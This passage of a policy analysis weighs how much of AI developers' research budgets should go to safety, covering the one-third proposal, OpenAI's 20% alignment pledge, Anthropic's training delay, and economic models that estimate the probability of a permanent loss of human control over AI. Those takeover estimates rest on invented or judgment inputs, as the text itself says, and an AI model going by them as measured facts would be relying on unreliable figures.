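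They may also have assumed that some research and development, such as designing a phone app, is neither safety nor capability work. If that work takes a third of the budget, safety and capabilities can each have a third. But under this reading, a company that classed half of its research as neither could spend 25% on safety and 25% on capabilities, which would meet the request for parity but not the one-third minimum.

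A company can reach the one-to-two ratio by moving money from other work to safety or by adding new money. If it spends 100 units, 1 of them on safety, it can move about 32 units from other work. If it cuts nothing else, it has to raise safety spending to 49.5 units, half of the 99 it spends on other work, and Hinton's thirtyfold increase becomes nearly fiftyfold. None of the versions specifies which method it means, although the first would slow capability work and the second need not.

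### The case for a round number

Jan Brauner, who co-wrote the paper, gave the plainest defence in a statement published by the University of Oxford (2024). He said that the AI world was pushing capabilities further "with safety and ethics as an afterthought", and that it had to reorient. On this view, the one-third figure signals how far priorities need to move. It does this well when spending starts at 1–3%, and its exact value hardly matters because a quarter or a half would convey the same message. For the same reason, it is little use for judging developers near the target, and could not show that one spending 28% was negligent.

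Hinton has a more practical argument, based on competition. He told BNN Bloomberg that he had little faith in companies individually choosing safety over profit, but that they might not object "if all of them had to do it", because it would be equally difficult for all of them. A round number helps here because rivals who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on a one-third share.

Whether it would be equally difficult for every developer depends on whether the third is a share of all compute or only of research compute. If two developers have 100 units of compute each, one might use 80 for customers and 20 for research, while the other does the reverse. A third of all compute is 33 units, which is more than the first developer's entire research programme but only about 42% of the second's. A third of research compute would be 7 units for the first and 27 for the second, so each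 would give up the same fraction of its research. Hinton's argument therefore fits the original request better than his own version.

Another worry about a fixed share is that companies would have to commit to it before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan finds that, among the constant-share rules tested in that economic model, committing early has little downside unless safety work also advances capabilities. A good deal of real safety work does, such as training on human feedback. The result also concerns keeping a share constant and doesn't specifically support one third.

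Hinton asks for compute in particular because he wants to run experiments on systems slightly less intelligent than people, while there is still a chance of staying in control. That is a good argument for spending early rather than saving the money until the experiments are too dangerous to run. The stakes also support spending more than 1%. CBS News reports his estimate of a 10–20% risk that AI eventually takes control from humans. But someone who accepts that estimate could reasonably favour a safety share of 10% or of 60%, depending on how much of the risk they think research can remove. Hinton doesn't claim to know, and in an interview on the Nobel Prize's *Geoffrey Hinton* page he says he wishes he had a "simple recipe" but has none.

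### Objections

The most obvious objection is that the figure is arbitrary, and Hinton's statements support it. Within six months he moved from 20–30% to a third without giving a new reason. For the invented developer, the difference between a fifth and a third of its compute is $2.3 billion a year, three times what it now spends on safety.

Deriving a figure doesn't necessarily make it better. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, November 2026) proposes devoting a quarter of compute to safety, on the grounds that safety often takes 20–30% of a nuclear plant's capital costs. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rates AI models on a single scale. ptd puts the strongest public model at 169 and assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points, which would make a model at 205 about 150 times as dangerous. ptd estimates that the worst AI attack so far did $3–6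 billion of damage. On the same assumption, a comparable attack by a model at 205 would do roughly $440–880 billion, a range that includes the $700 billion ptd gives for Chernobyl.

ptd admits that this is heavily simplified and inaccurate. The nuclear share also depends on what counts as safety in a plant, and there is no obvious reason why a share of building costs should carry over to computing power. In the end ptd defends the quarter as a middle-ground demand that could set a precedent, and calls it "obviously, not enough". That is a reasonable way to defend a negotiating position, and it would serve just as well for a third.

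The call also doesn't define which spending counts toward the third. If the invented developer counts its dual-use compute as work on "safety and ethical use", it already spends $2.09 billion and needs $1.6 billion more to reach a third of its research and development budget. On the strict count, it needs $2.9 billion more. Dean and Larsen devote a supplement of their disclosure proposal to the line between capability research and other research. Anyone who wanted to enforce the third would first have to draw such a line.

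The supply of researchers also limits how much safety compute a developer can use well. The hypothetical developer now spends $2.70 on safety compute for every dollar it pays its safety staff. If it gave safety a third of all its compute and hired nobody, that figure would rise to $28, and the same people could hardly run enough worthwhile experiments to use it all. The University of Toronto's *In his words* reports that Hinton said in October 2024 that many of the best young researchers should work on AI safety, and that governments should force large companies to provide the computing facilities they need. This would partly solve the problem if it includes people at universities, because far more researchers could then use the compute than the companies employ.

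Some critics reject the whole approach. The Decoder reported in 2023 that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had accused Bengio, Hinton and Russell of helping large AI companies argue for rules that would hold back open-source developers. He called this "regulatory capture" and thought people were overestimating what current systems could do. According to Insurance Journal, some companies complained of high compliance costs and disproportionate liability, and Russell replied that sandwich shops face more regulation than AI companies.

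These are objections to regulation in general, and they apply less to a spending share than to most rules. A $10 million licence is a trivial expense for a very large company but would put a small one out of business. A firm that spends $3 million on research and development would have to spend only $1 million of it on safety, so the burden at least shrinks with the company. LeCun's doubts about the risk itself are more damaging to the proposal, because without a serious risk there is little reason to spend a third of research and development on preventing it.

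### What became of the request

No developer appears to have accepted the one-third figure. When CBS News asked the companies named in its report how much of their compute went to safety research, none gave a number. Before the call, OpenAI had promised 20% of its compute for one safety programme. No government appears to have adopted the one-third figure either, for companies or for its own research grants, though public funding is spread over so many agencies that a partial adoption would be easy to miss. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project blog claims that no American statute explicitly mentions compute allocation. If that is right, Hinton's version would probably need a new law, as he requested.

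Hinton still thinks the current share is far too low. In April 2026 he told a conference in Geneva that "maybe one percent" of work on AI went into making it safer, and called this crazy, according to Malay Mail's *‘Like a car with no steering wheel’* (2026), which mentions no target for that share. Later that year, in Financial Express' *‘Same as pharma’*, he instead called for developers to convince a regulator before they release a model, as drug companies have to, which he says takes "about a billion dollars worth of work". Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* quotes him asking for developers to give an independent authority good statistical evidence that a model does more good than harm.

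This would replace a fixed share of research and development spending with a standard, and the share a company spent would then depend on how often it released models. At a billion dollars per release, the hypothetical developer would spend 9% of its research and development budget on meeting the standard if it released one model a year, and 36% if it released four. A billion dollars is a generous estimate of the cost of convincing a regulator, because it is close to the full cost of developing a new drug, and the successful drug's own trials account for only about a tenth of that.

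Others who co-wrote the 2023 paper have also made different demands. Dawn Song and Anca Dragan, who now work at Meta and Google DeepMind, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement by AI company employees, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing AI development, but it doesn't specify a share of spending for safety. In September, according to Dnes.bg's *Кръстникът на ИИ отново предупреждава*, Russell called for a law against developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people, and Hinton said it would be very foolish to develop it without a scientific consensus that it could be done safely. None of this is a retraction of the call for one third, since a company could spend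 that share on safety and still need a regulator's permission to release a model.

Most of the newer proposals by other people focus on how much compute should go to capability research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes minimum shares for safety research and customers, but specifies only "some percent" for each. Dean and Larsen give an example of a slowed-down company that uses 20% of its compute for capability research and 51% for customers. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose giving companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest work, but only after automated AI research passes a danger threshold.

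A limit on capability research can have quite different results from a minimum for safety research. A developer that moved half the compute it uses for capability research to serving customers would satisfy many limits without running any more safety experiments. But the move would give its existing safety researchers more time before the next model arrived, which the call for one third, taken literally, does not guarantee.

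## Working out the right share from risk and returns

A developer could calculate its safety share instead of borrowing one from another industry or settling on a round number. It would increase safety spending as long as the next dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected harm. Expected harm is the damage a disaster would do multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster counts as $10 billion.

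### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer has a budget B of $10 billion and spends a share s of it on safety. If it spent nothing on safety, the expected loss to society would be E. Each additional percentage point of the budget removes the same fraction of whatever expected loss remains, and k measures how effective the spending is. The total cost is the remaining expected loss plus the money spent:

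total cost = E × e^(−ks) + sB

At k = 5, spending another 1% of the budget ($100 million) removes about 5% of the remaining loss, and spending 14% halves it. At k = 0.5, another 1% removes about 0.5%, and spending the whole budget would remove only 39%.

A small increase in s costs B per unit and saves kE × e^(−ks) per unit. The total cost is lowest where the two are equal, which gives:

best share = ln(kE/B) / k

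The term kE/B is the harm that the first dollar prevents. If that harm is less than a dollar, the formula gives a negative number and the best share is zero. If the formula gives more than 1, the best share is the whole budget.

With E = $10 billion and k = 5, the first dollar prevents $5 of harm. Later dollars prevent less because there is less harm left to prevent. At 32% of the budget, the next dollar prevents $1 of harm. By then the developer has spent $3.2 billion and cut the expected loss to $2 billion. The table shows the best share for other values, with safety research getting harder from left to right.

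| Expected loss without safety spending | k = 20 | k = 5 | k = 2 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 15% | 32% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| $100 billion | 26% | 78% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

If research is very easy, the developer can remove most of the danger cheaply and stop. As research gets harder, each dollar achieves less, but more harm is left to prevent, so the best share can rise. If research is hard enough, even the first dollar isn't worth spending. As k falls from 5 to 0.5, meaning research gets harder, the best share falls from 32% to zero when the stakes are modest and rises from 78% to 100% when they are high. So unsolved problems call for a larger share under some combinations of stakes and difficulty but not others.

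The 100% figures shouldn't be taken literally. With E = $100 billion and k = 0.5, even the last dollar of the budget would prevent about $3 of harm, so the optimal spending under the formula exceeds the developer's budget. But the example leaves out that a developer that spent everything on safety would train no new models, which would presumably remove much of the expected loss. A result near 100% is therefore an argument for slowing or stopping capability work.

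The same amount of safety spending can be a very different share of different budgets, as with the airliner and the drug compared earlier. If the budget doubles to $20 billion while the expected loss and the effectiveness of each safety dollar stay the same, the best amount to spend on safety is still $3.2 billion, but its share of the budget falls from 32% to 16%.

### Jones's estimate for the United States

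The Stanford economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applied similar reasoning to a whole country. In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk that AI kills everyone. They should keep spending until the consumption they give up is worth as much to them as the extra chance of survival. The risk depends on spending x as follows:

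risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, and α is the effectiveness of the spending. The curve has the same shape as in the worked example, except that some risk remains however much people spend.

Jones's baseline is a 1% risk that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He values a life at $10 million, as US agencies commonly do when they write safety rules, and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

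The result is so large because of the value placed on life. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). The next table shows how the result changes when Jones varies one input at a time.

| Input | Lower value | Best spending, % of GDP | Higher value | Best spending, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
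| Risk with no spending (baseline 1%) | 0.5% | 8.3 | 2% | 23.2 |
| Part of the risk that spending can remove (50%) | 20% | 5.9 | 80% | 20.8 |
| Part of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove (50%) | 20% | 7.2 | 80% | 12.5 |
| Value of a life ($10 million) | $5 million | 8.3 | $15 million | 20.2 |
| Years until the risk arrives (10) | 5 | 16.9 | 20 | 10.2 |

In the third row, as in the worked example, the best level of spending is below the baseline whether spending is less effective or more effective. Including one future generation the same size as the present population raises the baseline result to 29.5%.

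The best level of spending can also fairly easily come out at zero. Jones calculates that people should spend nothing if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending is a fifth as effective as he assumes. In his 10 million simulations, with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, the best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs. In the published abstract, Jones concludes more cautiously that at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios he considers.

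The weakest input is effectiveness, for which Jones has no data. He tries values from useless to nearly perfect, which is an honest way to treat an unknown, but the average over that range isn't evidence of the true value. In an interview for Stanford's business school, he told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't name the exact number but it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

DT Next reports an estimate that safety spending is 0.03% of what Jones said could be justified. If that amount is 1% of GDP, which Gilson gives as more than $310 billion a year, the estimate is a little over $90 million a year. This looks too low for 2026. According to Gan, Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter. If half of that was for research and 6% of the research compute went to safety, Anthropic spent about $170 million on safety compute in those three months.

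### A share of GDP and a share of a company's budget

Jones's 15.8% is a share of the whole country's income, because everyone's life is at risk and everyone would pay. It is not an estimate of what share of its budget an AI developer should spend on safety. Even 1% of GDP is about 28 times the $11 billion research and development budget of the hypothetical developer used earlier.

The spending in his model could also take many forms. He compares it with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Most of that cost was lost output, and none of it would have appeared in a research budget. Protection against AI risks might likewise include faster vaccine production, in case someone uses AI to design a virus, or better security for power stations.

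Converting a share of GDP into a company's share requires deciding how much of the work AI companies should do. Suppose the country should spend $310 billion, and five developers with research and development budgets of $11 billion each should together do a tenth of the work. Each would then spend $6.2 billion, or 56% of its budget. If they should do a hundredth of it, the share would be 5.6%. Jones's model doesn't help to choose between these, so it can't support any particular ratio for developers.

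### Taking compute from customers or from capability research

Within a company, the cost of extra safety work depends on what the chips would otherwise have done. Gan models a company that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. The model covers the period in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its hazard, meaning the chance per month that it happens if it hasn't already, is:

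hazard = (danger of having the current model + danger per unit of progress × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

Safety knowledge accumulates, so work done early reduces the hazard in every later month. A regulator tries to minimize the total hazard, but can't reduce the value of the services customers receive over the 18 months by more than 11.5%, or delay any level of capability by more than a year.

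If the regulator takes compute only from customers and keeps the safety share constant, it can raise that share from 5% to 14.8%, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. If it instead concentrates the safety work early, starting with more than a third of all compute and returning to 5% by the halfway point in capability, the probability falls to 51% with the same loss of services. When Gan starts from a 25% probability instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

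Those two headline results are not independent evidence that the policy works. Gan gets the lower starting probability by scaling all the hazards down by the same factor, and in both cases the policy cuts the total hazard by a little under half.

Taking the compute from capability research also slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time. In the baseline, this reduces the hazard by 25% more per unit of compute. But it also delays better models for customers and the end of the period, when capability research stops and frees its chips. If customers could use all of those chips immediately, the delay would lose a lot of value, and it would be better to take the safety compute from customers. If they couldn't use any of them, some of the compute should come from capability research too.

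The answer also depends on how a company divides its compute. If more than 64% goes to capability research, taking safety compute from that research causes little delay and sacrifices less than taking it from customers, however much compute customers could use later. Gan calculates from Anthropic's financial filing that at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 was for paying customers. That leaves at least 73%, which suggests that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research. However, the 73% also covers free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%.

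Most of the numbers behind these results are judgments. The 18 months, the 75%, and an estimate that strict safety rules would lower the probability to 40% all come from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan interprets that estimate as the effect of a 12-month pause and uses it to set how productive safety research is. The fall to 51% therefore depends on a forecasting group's opinion of how well safety research works.

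In Gan's own tests, if safety research is a quarter as productive and the underlying dangers are unchanged, the probability starts at 97.9%, and a constant safety share of 14.5% lowers it only to 96.8%. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends when AI surpasses human scientists. If the danger instead continues at full strength until further safety research reduces it, the same safety share leaves the probability above 99%. These results are more useful for comparing sources of compute than for predicting how much safety a given share would provide.

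### Why a company's best share is lower than society's

In the worked example, E includes harm to everyone, but a company that would bear only a tenth of a $100 billion expected loss has reason to act as though the loss were $10 billion. At k = 5, the company's best share is 32%, while society's is 78%. At k = 0.5, the company's is zero and society's is 100%.

This gap can arise even if the company is careful and judges the danger correctly. A company worth $500 billion can't lose more than that in a disaster that costs $5 trillion, so at least nine-tenths of the harm falls on others. The legal cap on American nuclear operators' liability has a similar effect.

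Competition widens the gap. Suppose each dollar of capability work is worth $3 to the company because it wins customers from rivals. Moving a dollar to safety then costs the company $3, and at k = 5 its best share falls from 32% to 10%. That extra cost shouldn't count as a loss to society, because rivals gain what the company loses.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a companion model to estimate how these forces affect the speed of development when three companies compete. In the model, a disaster at any company ruins all three, and arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize. The companies would accept another month of delay for a 0.25 percentage point cut in the total hazard if they acted together, but would require a cut of 8.3 points if they acted separately. Half a point of the difference arises because each company counts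 only a third of the hazard it adds, and 7.5 points come from the prize.

If the companies compete, they finish in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. At the pace that maximises their combined profits, they finish in 69 months and the probability falls to 6%. If they can agree to a delay of no more than a year, the probability is 47%.

These figures are uncertain because Gan has no measurement of how much arriving early helps a company win. Gan instead sets that value so that competing companies choose to spend 50% of their compute on capability research, and the large effect of the prize follows mostly from that choice. Even the 69-month pace may not be best for society, because the calculation leaves out harm to everyone outside the companies, which would favour going slower, and the benefits of better models to customers, which would favour going faster.

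The model shows a problem with judging developers by their safety share alone. When Gan makes all three companies spend 25% of their compute on safety instead of 5%, moving fast becomes less dangerous, so they raise capability research from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 54%, compared with 4% if they also agreed on a common pace. The model exaggerates this increase in capability research, since it leaves no compute for customers and real companies need revenue. But a smaller increase is plausible, and the safety share would not show it.

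Other economic models support the general conclusion. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that with enough firms, each races towards human-level AI even though it expects to lose by reaching it. They explain that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that choose how fast to advance and find that restraint is easier to sustain if the firms take society's losses into account.

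Competition can slow companies down as well as hurry them. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a firm may hold back too long while it waits to learn from its rivals' experiments.

The gap between private and social interests also varies with the kind of safety work. A developer has a strong financial reason to stop its model from deleting a customer's files, because the customer would leave. It has much less financial reason to guard against a small chance of disaster for people who aren't its customers. A company's total safety share could therefore look adequate even if most of the money went to problems its customers would notice.

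Jones suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. In the worked example, making the company pay for the full expected loss would also close the part of the gap caused by harm to others, but not the part caused by competition for customers.

### Choosing a share without knowing k or E

Nobody has reliable values of k and E for AI, but one can still use the worked example by listing possible values and choosing the share with the lowest average cost. Suppose k is equally likely to be 5 or 0.5, and E is equally likely to be $10 billion or $100 billion. The best shares for the four combinations are 32%, 0%, 78% and 100%, which average about 53%, but the single share with the lowest average cost is about 93%.

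| Safety share | Average total cost |
|---|---|
| 0% | $55.0 billion |
| 6% | $47.7 billion |
| 33% | $31.8 billion |
| 50% | $28.7 billion |
| 93% | $26.8 billion |

The best choice is well above the average because spending too much can waste at most the $10 billion budget, while spending too little can leave many times that in expected harm. For the same reason, Jones's 8.1% is not quite an answer to how much a government should spend. It is the average of the best spending in each simulation, and a government doesn't know which simulation matches reality.

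The table shows that the exact share matters little once it is high. Raising it from 50% to 93% saves less than $2 billion, while raising it from 6% to a third saves about $16 billion. But the best share depends heavily on the chance of the $100 billion loss. If that chance is 10% instead of 50%, the best share falls to 41%, and if it is 1%, to about 26%. People who disagree about how likely the loss is can therefore use the same formula and still disagree about the right share.

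The one-third figure requires fairly moderate assumptions. For a $10 billion budget and values of k between 0.5 and 10, a third is the best share when the expected loss is between $9 billion and $28 billion, equivalent to roughly a 1–3% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. If the chance is 10%, the best share is much more than a third at k = 5, but zero if research is as unproductive as k = 0.05.

An industry comparison doesn't avoid these unknowns. The drug industry's figures range from 4% to 92% depending on what counts as safety, and the average cost in this example would be about $50 billion at 4% and $27 billion at 92%. The drug industry's accounts wouldn't help a developer choose between those percentages.

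The comparison's one advantage is that drug companies did find uses for the money. The formula would put 93% of a budget into safety research even if the developer had run out of researchers and good ideas long before reaching that amount. A formula with invented inputs can also look more scientific than an honest guess.

The marginal rule is most useful for judging a particular proposal, because the developer doesn't need to know the whole curve. A $100 million project that might prevent a $1 trillion disaster is worthwhile if it lowers the disaster's probability by more than 0.01 percentage points. For a misuse classifier, the developer could estimate the reduction from how many test attacks it blocks and how often people attempt such attacks. For alignment research, the estimate would be mostly judgment, but reviewers could ask the researchers what they expect to learn and how the company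 would act on it.

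## What happens when a share becomes a promise or a legal minimum

A developer that chooses its own safety share can abandon it as soon as another team wants the chips. A public promise or a law makes that harder, but its exact wording matters a great deal. OpenAI's safety researchers learned this after the company promised a share in July 2023.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Because of the words "to date", the pledge didn't cover chips OpenAI might buy later. This limit was easy to miss, and a South China Morning Post headline described the project as taking a fifth of OpenAI's computing power.

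The timing was also unclear. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a source who said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1–2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

To see how much these readings differ, suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could deliver 100 units of compute a year, and the company's total compute then doubled every year until it reached 800 units.

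| Reading of the pledge | Units for alignment, years 1 to 4 | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of everything OpenAI has | 20, 40, 80, 160 | 20% |
| A fifth of the July 2023 compute, every year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the July 2023 compute, every year | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1.3% |
| 1% of the July 2023 compute for three years, then 17% | 1, 1, 1, 17 | 1.3% |

The most generous reading gives alignment fifteen times as much compute as the least generous. Leaving most of it to the last year could make sense, because OpenAI planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on vast amounts of compute. But a company that only wanted to delay committing the compute would choose the same schedule.

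About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got a much smaller allocation in the company's quarterly budgets, and OpenAI's leadership routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. In May 2024, less than a year after the announcement, the company disbanded the team, which was by then down to about 25 people.

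The sources were anonymous, but Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said publicly when he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. The evidence strongly suggests that the company didn't do what most people thought it had promised.

Proving a breach would be harder. OpenAI pledged the compute to the alignment problem, not to one team, and said it expected many teams to contribute. It could have argued that work elsewhere in the company counted, or that most of the compute was due in 2027. It couldn't have counted its ordinary work on making ChatGPT safe, since it had described the new team's work as additional to that. A pledge that specified how many chip-hours were due each year and what they could be used for would have left much less to argue about.

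### Moves of compute and staff in 2026

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, has said that the company moved 5–10% of its compute toward safety. The 5–10% is the amount moved, so safety's total share depends on what it had before. If it had 2% of the compute, it would now have 7–12%, and if it had 10%, it would now have 15–20%.

It also matters which safety work received the compute. Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead. If a developer uses 100 units of compute and half of that work needs monitoring at a 20% overhead, the monitoring takes another 10 units, or 9% of the new total. Monitoring alone could therefore account for a move of 5–10%, without any extra research experiments. That may be an excellent use of compute, but it isn't what people calling for more alignment research have in mind.

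Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a different kind of reallocation on 30 November 2026. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company postponed training its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from teams that train and run its models, and was now moving more than 100 others. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that Amodei said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety by January.

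The staff moves would barely change a safety spending ratio. If 100 people cost $600,000 each, they cost $60 million a year, while Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure at an annual rate of more than $22 billion in the second quarter of 2026. The moves are much larger as a share of safety staff. Glass.ai's search of public profiles found only 119 people in safety roles at Anthropic, although the company said that count was far too low.

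The delay would affect the ratio more, but probably only until the training run starts in January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller experiments continue in the meantime and will make up for some of the lost time. But WPXI cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a six-week delay holds back roughly as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then.

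Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and that the company alone decides when the safety work is good enough. It also notes that Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month". The blog treats this as a reason for cynicism about the November announcement, but the disclosure also makes the delay more believable, because a false statement in a prospectus carries a much greater risk of legal penalties than one in an essay on a chief executive's website.

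### China's safety funds

Governments have imposed minimum spending on other industries for years. In November 2022, China's finance and emergency management ministries issued revised measures requiring companies in hazardous industries to set money aside for production safety. Coal mines must set aside a fixed amount per tonne, whatever the price of coal. The amount is 50 yuan for mines prone to sudden bursts of gas or rock, 30 yuan for mines with certain other serious hazards, 15 yuan for other underground mines and 5 yuan for open pits.

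For companies that make or store dangerous goods, the amount depends on the previous year's revenue, in bands like those of an income tax:

| Part of annual revenue | Rate |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 million yuan | 4.5% |
| 10 million to 100 million yuan | 2.25% |
| 100 million to 1 billion yuan | 0.55% |
| Above 1 billion yuan | 0.2% |

A company with revenue of 10 million yuan sets aside 450,000 yuan, or 4.5%, while one with revenue of 2 billion yuan sets aside about 9.4 million yuan, or less than 0.5%. The ministries evidently didn't believe that the cost of safety rises in proportion to sales. Anyone who wants every AI developer to spend the same share, such as the third of research and development that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called for, would have to explain why the cost does rise that way in AI.

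The measures list what companies may buy with the money. Companies may not spend it on their own employees' pay and benefits, or on safety equipment that the law requires them to build into a new plant. These exclusions make it harder to relabel ordinary costs as safety, but they also leave out a lot of real safety work. Under the same rules, an AI developer couldn't count its alignment researchers' salaries, and a nuclear builder couldn't count the thick walls of a new containment building.

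A company can also set money aside without spending it. It may stop paying into its fund once the balance reaches three times the amount due for the previous year. A company with steady revenue could therefore comply with this part of the rules for about three years without buying anything, though it would presumably break other safety laws. The fund's advantage is that managers can't easily divert the money to other uses in a bad year.

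Deaths in Chinese coal mines fell from about 2.8 per million tonnes in 2005, the year after China introduced the set-aside for coal, to 0.044 in 2021. During those years, the government also closed thousands of small mines, while the remaining ones replaced miners with machines and faced stricter inspections. The set-aside may have paid for some of the improvement, but the death rate doesn't show how much, or whether the mines would have bought the same equipment anyway to satisfy the inspectors.

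### The American rule for health insurers

The United States sets a minimum share for health insurers, and there is better evidence about its effects. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires them to spend at least 80% of premiums on care and on improving its quality if they insure individuals and small employers, and at least 85% if they insure large employers. The basic formula is:

medical loss ratio = (medical claims + quality improvement) / (premiums − taxes and regulatory fees)

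Insurers that fall short refund the difference to their customers. For example, an insurer that collects $100 million in premiums after taxes and fees, pays $74 million in claims and spends $3 million on quality improvement has a ratio of 77%. If the minimum is 80%, the insurer owes $3 million. In practice, the government averages the ratio over three years and makes allowances for small insurers. The first refunds, in 2012, totaled about $1.1 billion.

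That insurer could avoid the refund by relabeling $3 million of office costs as quality improvement. Federal examiners found insurers counting overheads such as office space and marketing in this category. Some insurers also paid doctors and hospitals bonuses unrelated to the quality of care and counted them as claims. In 2022, the Department of Health and Human Services tightened its definitions of quality improvement spending and of the bonuses that count as claims. Starting in 2018, the department had tried to simplify matters by letting insurers claim 0.8% of premiums as quality improvement without showing what they had spent, but a federal court struck down that option in 2021.

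Requiring insurers to spend a minimum share of premiums on care also gives them a reason to let medical bills grow, which may be a bigger problem than relabelling. An insurer that has to spend at least 80% of premiums on care can keep at most 20% for administration and profit. If it spends $80 million on care, it can keep $20 million. If it spends $100 million and raises premiums to $125 million, it can keep $25 million.

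Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2019), in *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance*, tested whether this happened by comparing insurers that had been well below the minimum with those closer to it or above it. Spending on claims rose almost one-for-one with an insurer's shortfall, by about 7% in the individual market and 2% in the employer market. Premiums didn't fall, so insurers met the target largely by spending more on claims.

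Some of the extra spending may have paid for better care, and an AI safety minimum with the same effect would at least increase safety spending. But an insurer's claims are mostly bills from hospitals and doctors, which an auditor can check against the treatment provided. AI developers do most of their safety work themselves, so an auditor would have no outside bills to check for that work.

### How an AI developer could meet a minimum

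Suppose a law requires AI developers to spend 15% of research and development on safety. The hypothetical developer used earlier spends $11 billion on research and development, of which $0.74 billion (6.7%) is safety spending on a strict count. It would need to spend $1.65 billion on safety, which is $0.91 billion more than it does now.

The cheapest way to comply is to relabel existing work. The developer also spends $1.35 billion on dual-use work, and if it can persuade an auditor to count two-thirds of that as safety, it complies without changing what it does. This might not require lying, because training on human feedback does make models safer, and the engineers who do it might sincerely prefer to call it safety work. Without a target, a developer has less reason to care what the work is called, so a ratio can be reasonably informative before it becomes a rule.

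The developer can also raise the share by reducing its reported research and development spending. With safety spending of $0.74 billion, it would reach 15% if research and development fell to about $4.9 billion. Many supporters of a minimum would welcome this if the developer cancelled training runs, but they would have achieved nothing if it booked research as a cost of serving customers or paid another company to do it.

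If the developer does spend more, the law gives it no reason to spend well. Suppose its researchers find a $5 million test for dangerous abilities that works as well as its current $50 million test. If the developer is at the legal minimum, switching tests would force it to find another $45 million of safety spending or cut its non-safety research, so the easiest choice is to keep the expensive test. The developer might also run one very large experiment rather than hire ten good researchers, because the experiment uses up the money with much less effort.

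A minimum still has some use. A 15% minimum requires the developer to spend about 18 cents on safety for each extra dollar of other research, and a one-third minimum would require 50 cents. This works like a tax on capability research, except that the developer keeps the money for its own safety teams. It would slow capability work somewhat even if those teams achieved nothing.

A minimum also protects safety budgets from people who want to spend them on something else. The Atomic Energy Commission took money from its reactor safety tests to pay for breeder reactors, and OpenAI's alignment team lost its arguments over chips quarter after quarter. A legal minimum would have given the researchers a rule to cite. It works best for a developer that is far below the minimum and has good experiments waiting to be run, and badly for one that is near the minimum and running out of ideas.

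### Standards that let spending follow

A government can say what a developer must show before it trains or releases a model, instead of setting a share, and let the developer work out the cost. Suppose a misuse classifier must block 99.9% of a set of attacks that an independent tester keeps secret. If one developer meets that requirement with $20 million and another needs $200 million, both pass. A minimum share could penalise the first developer for spending less to reach the same result.

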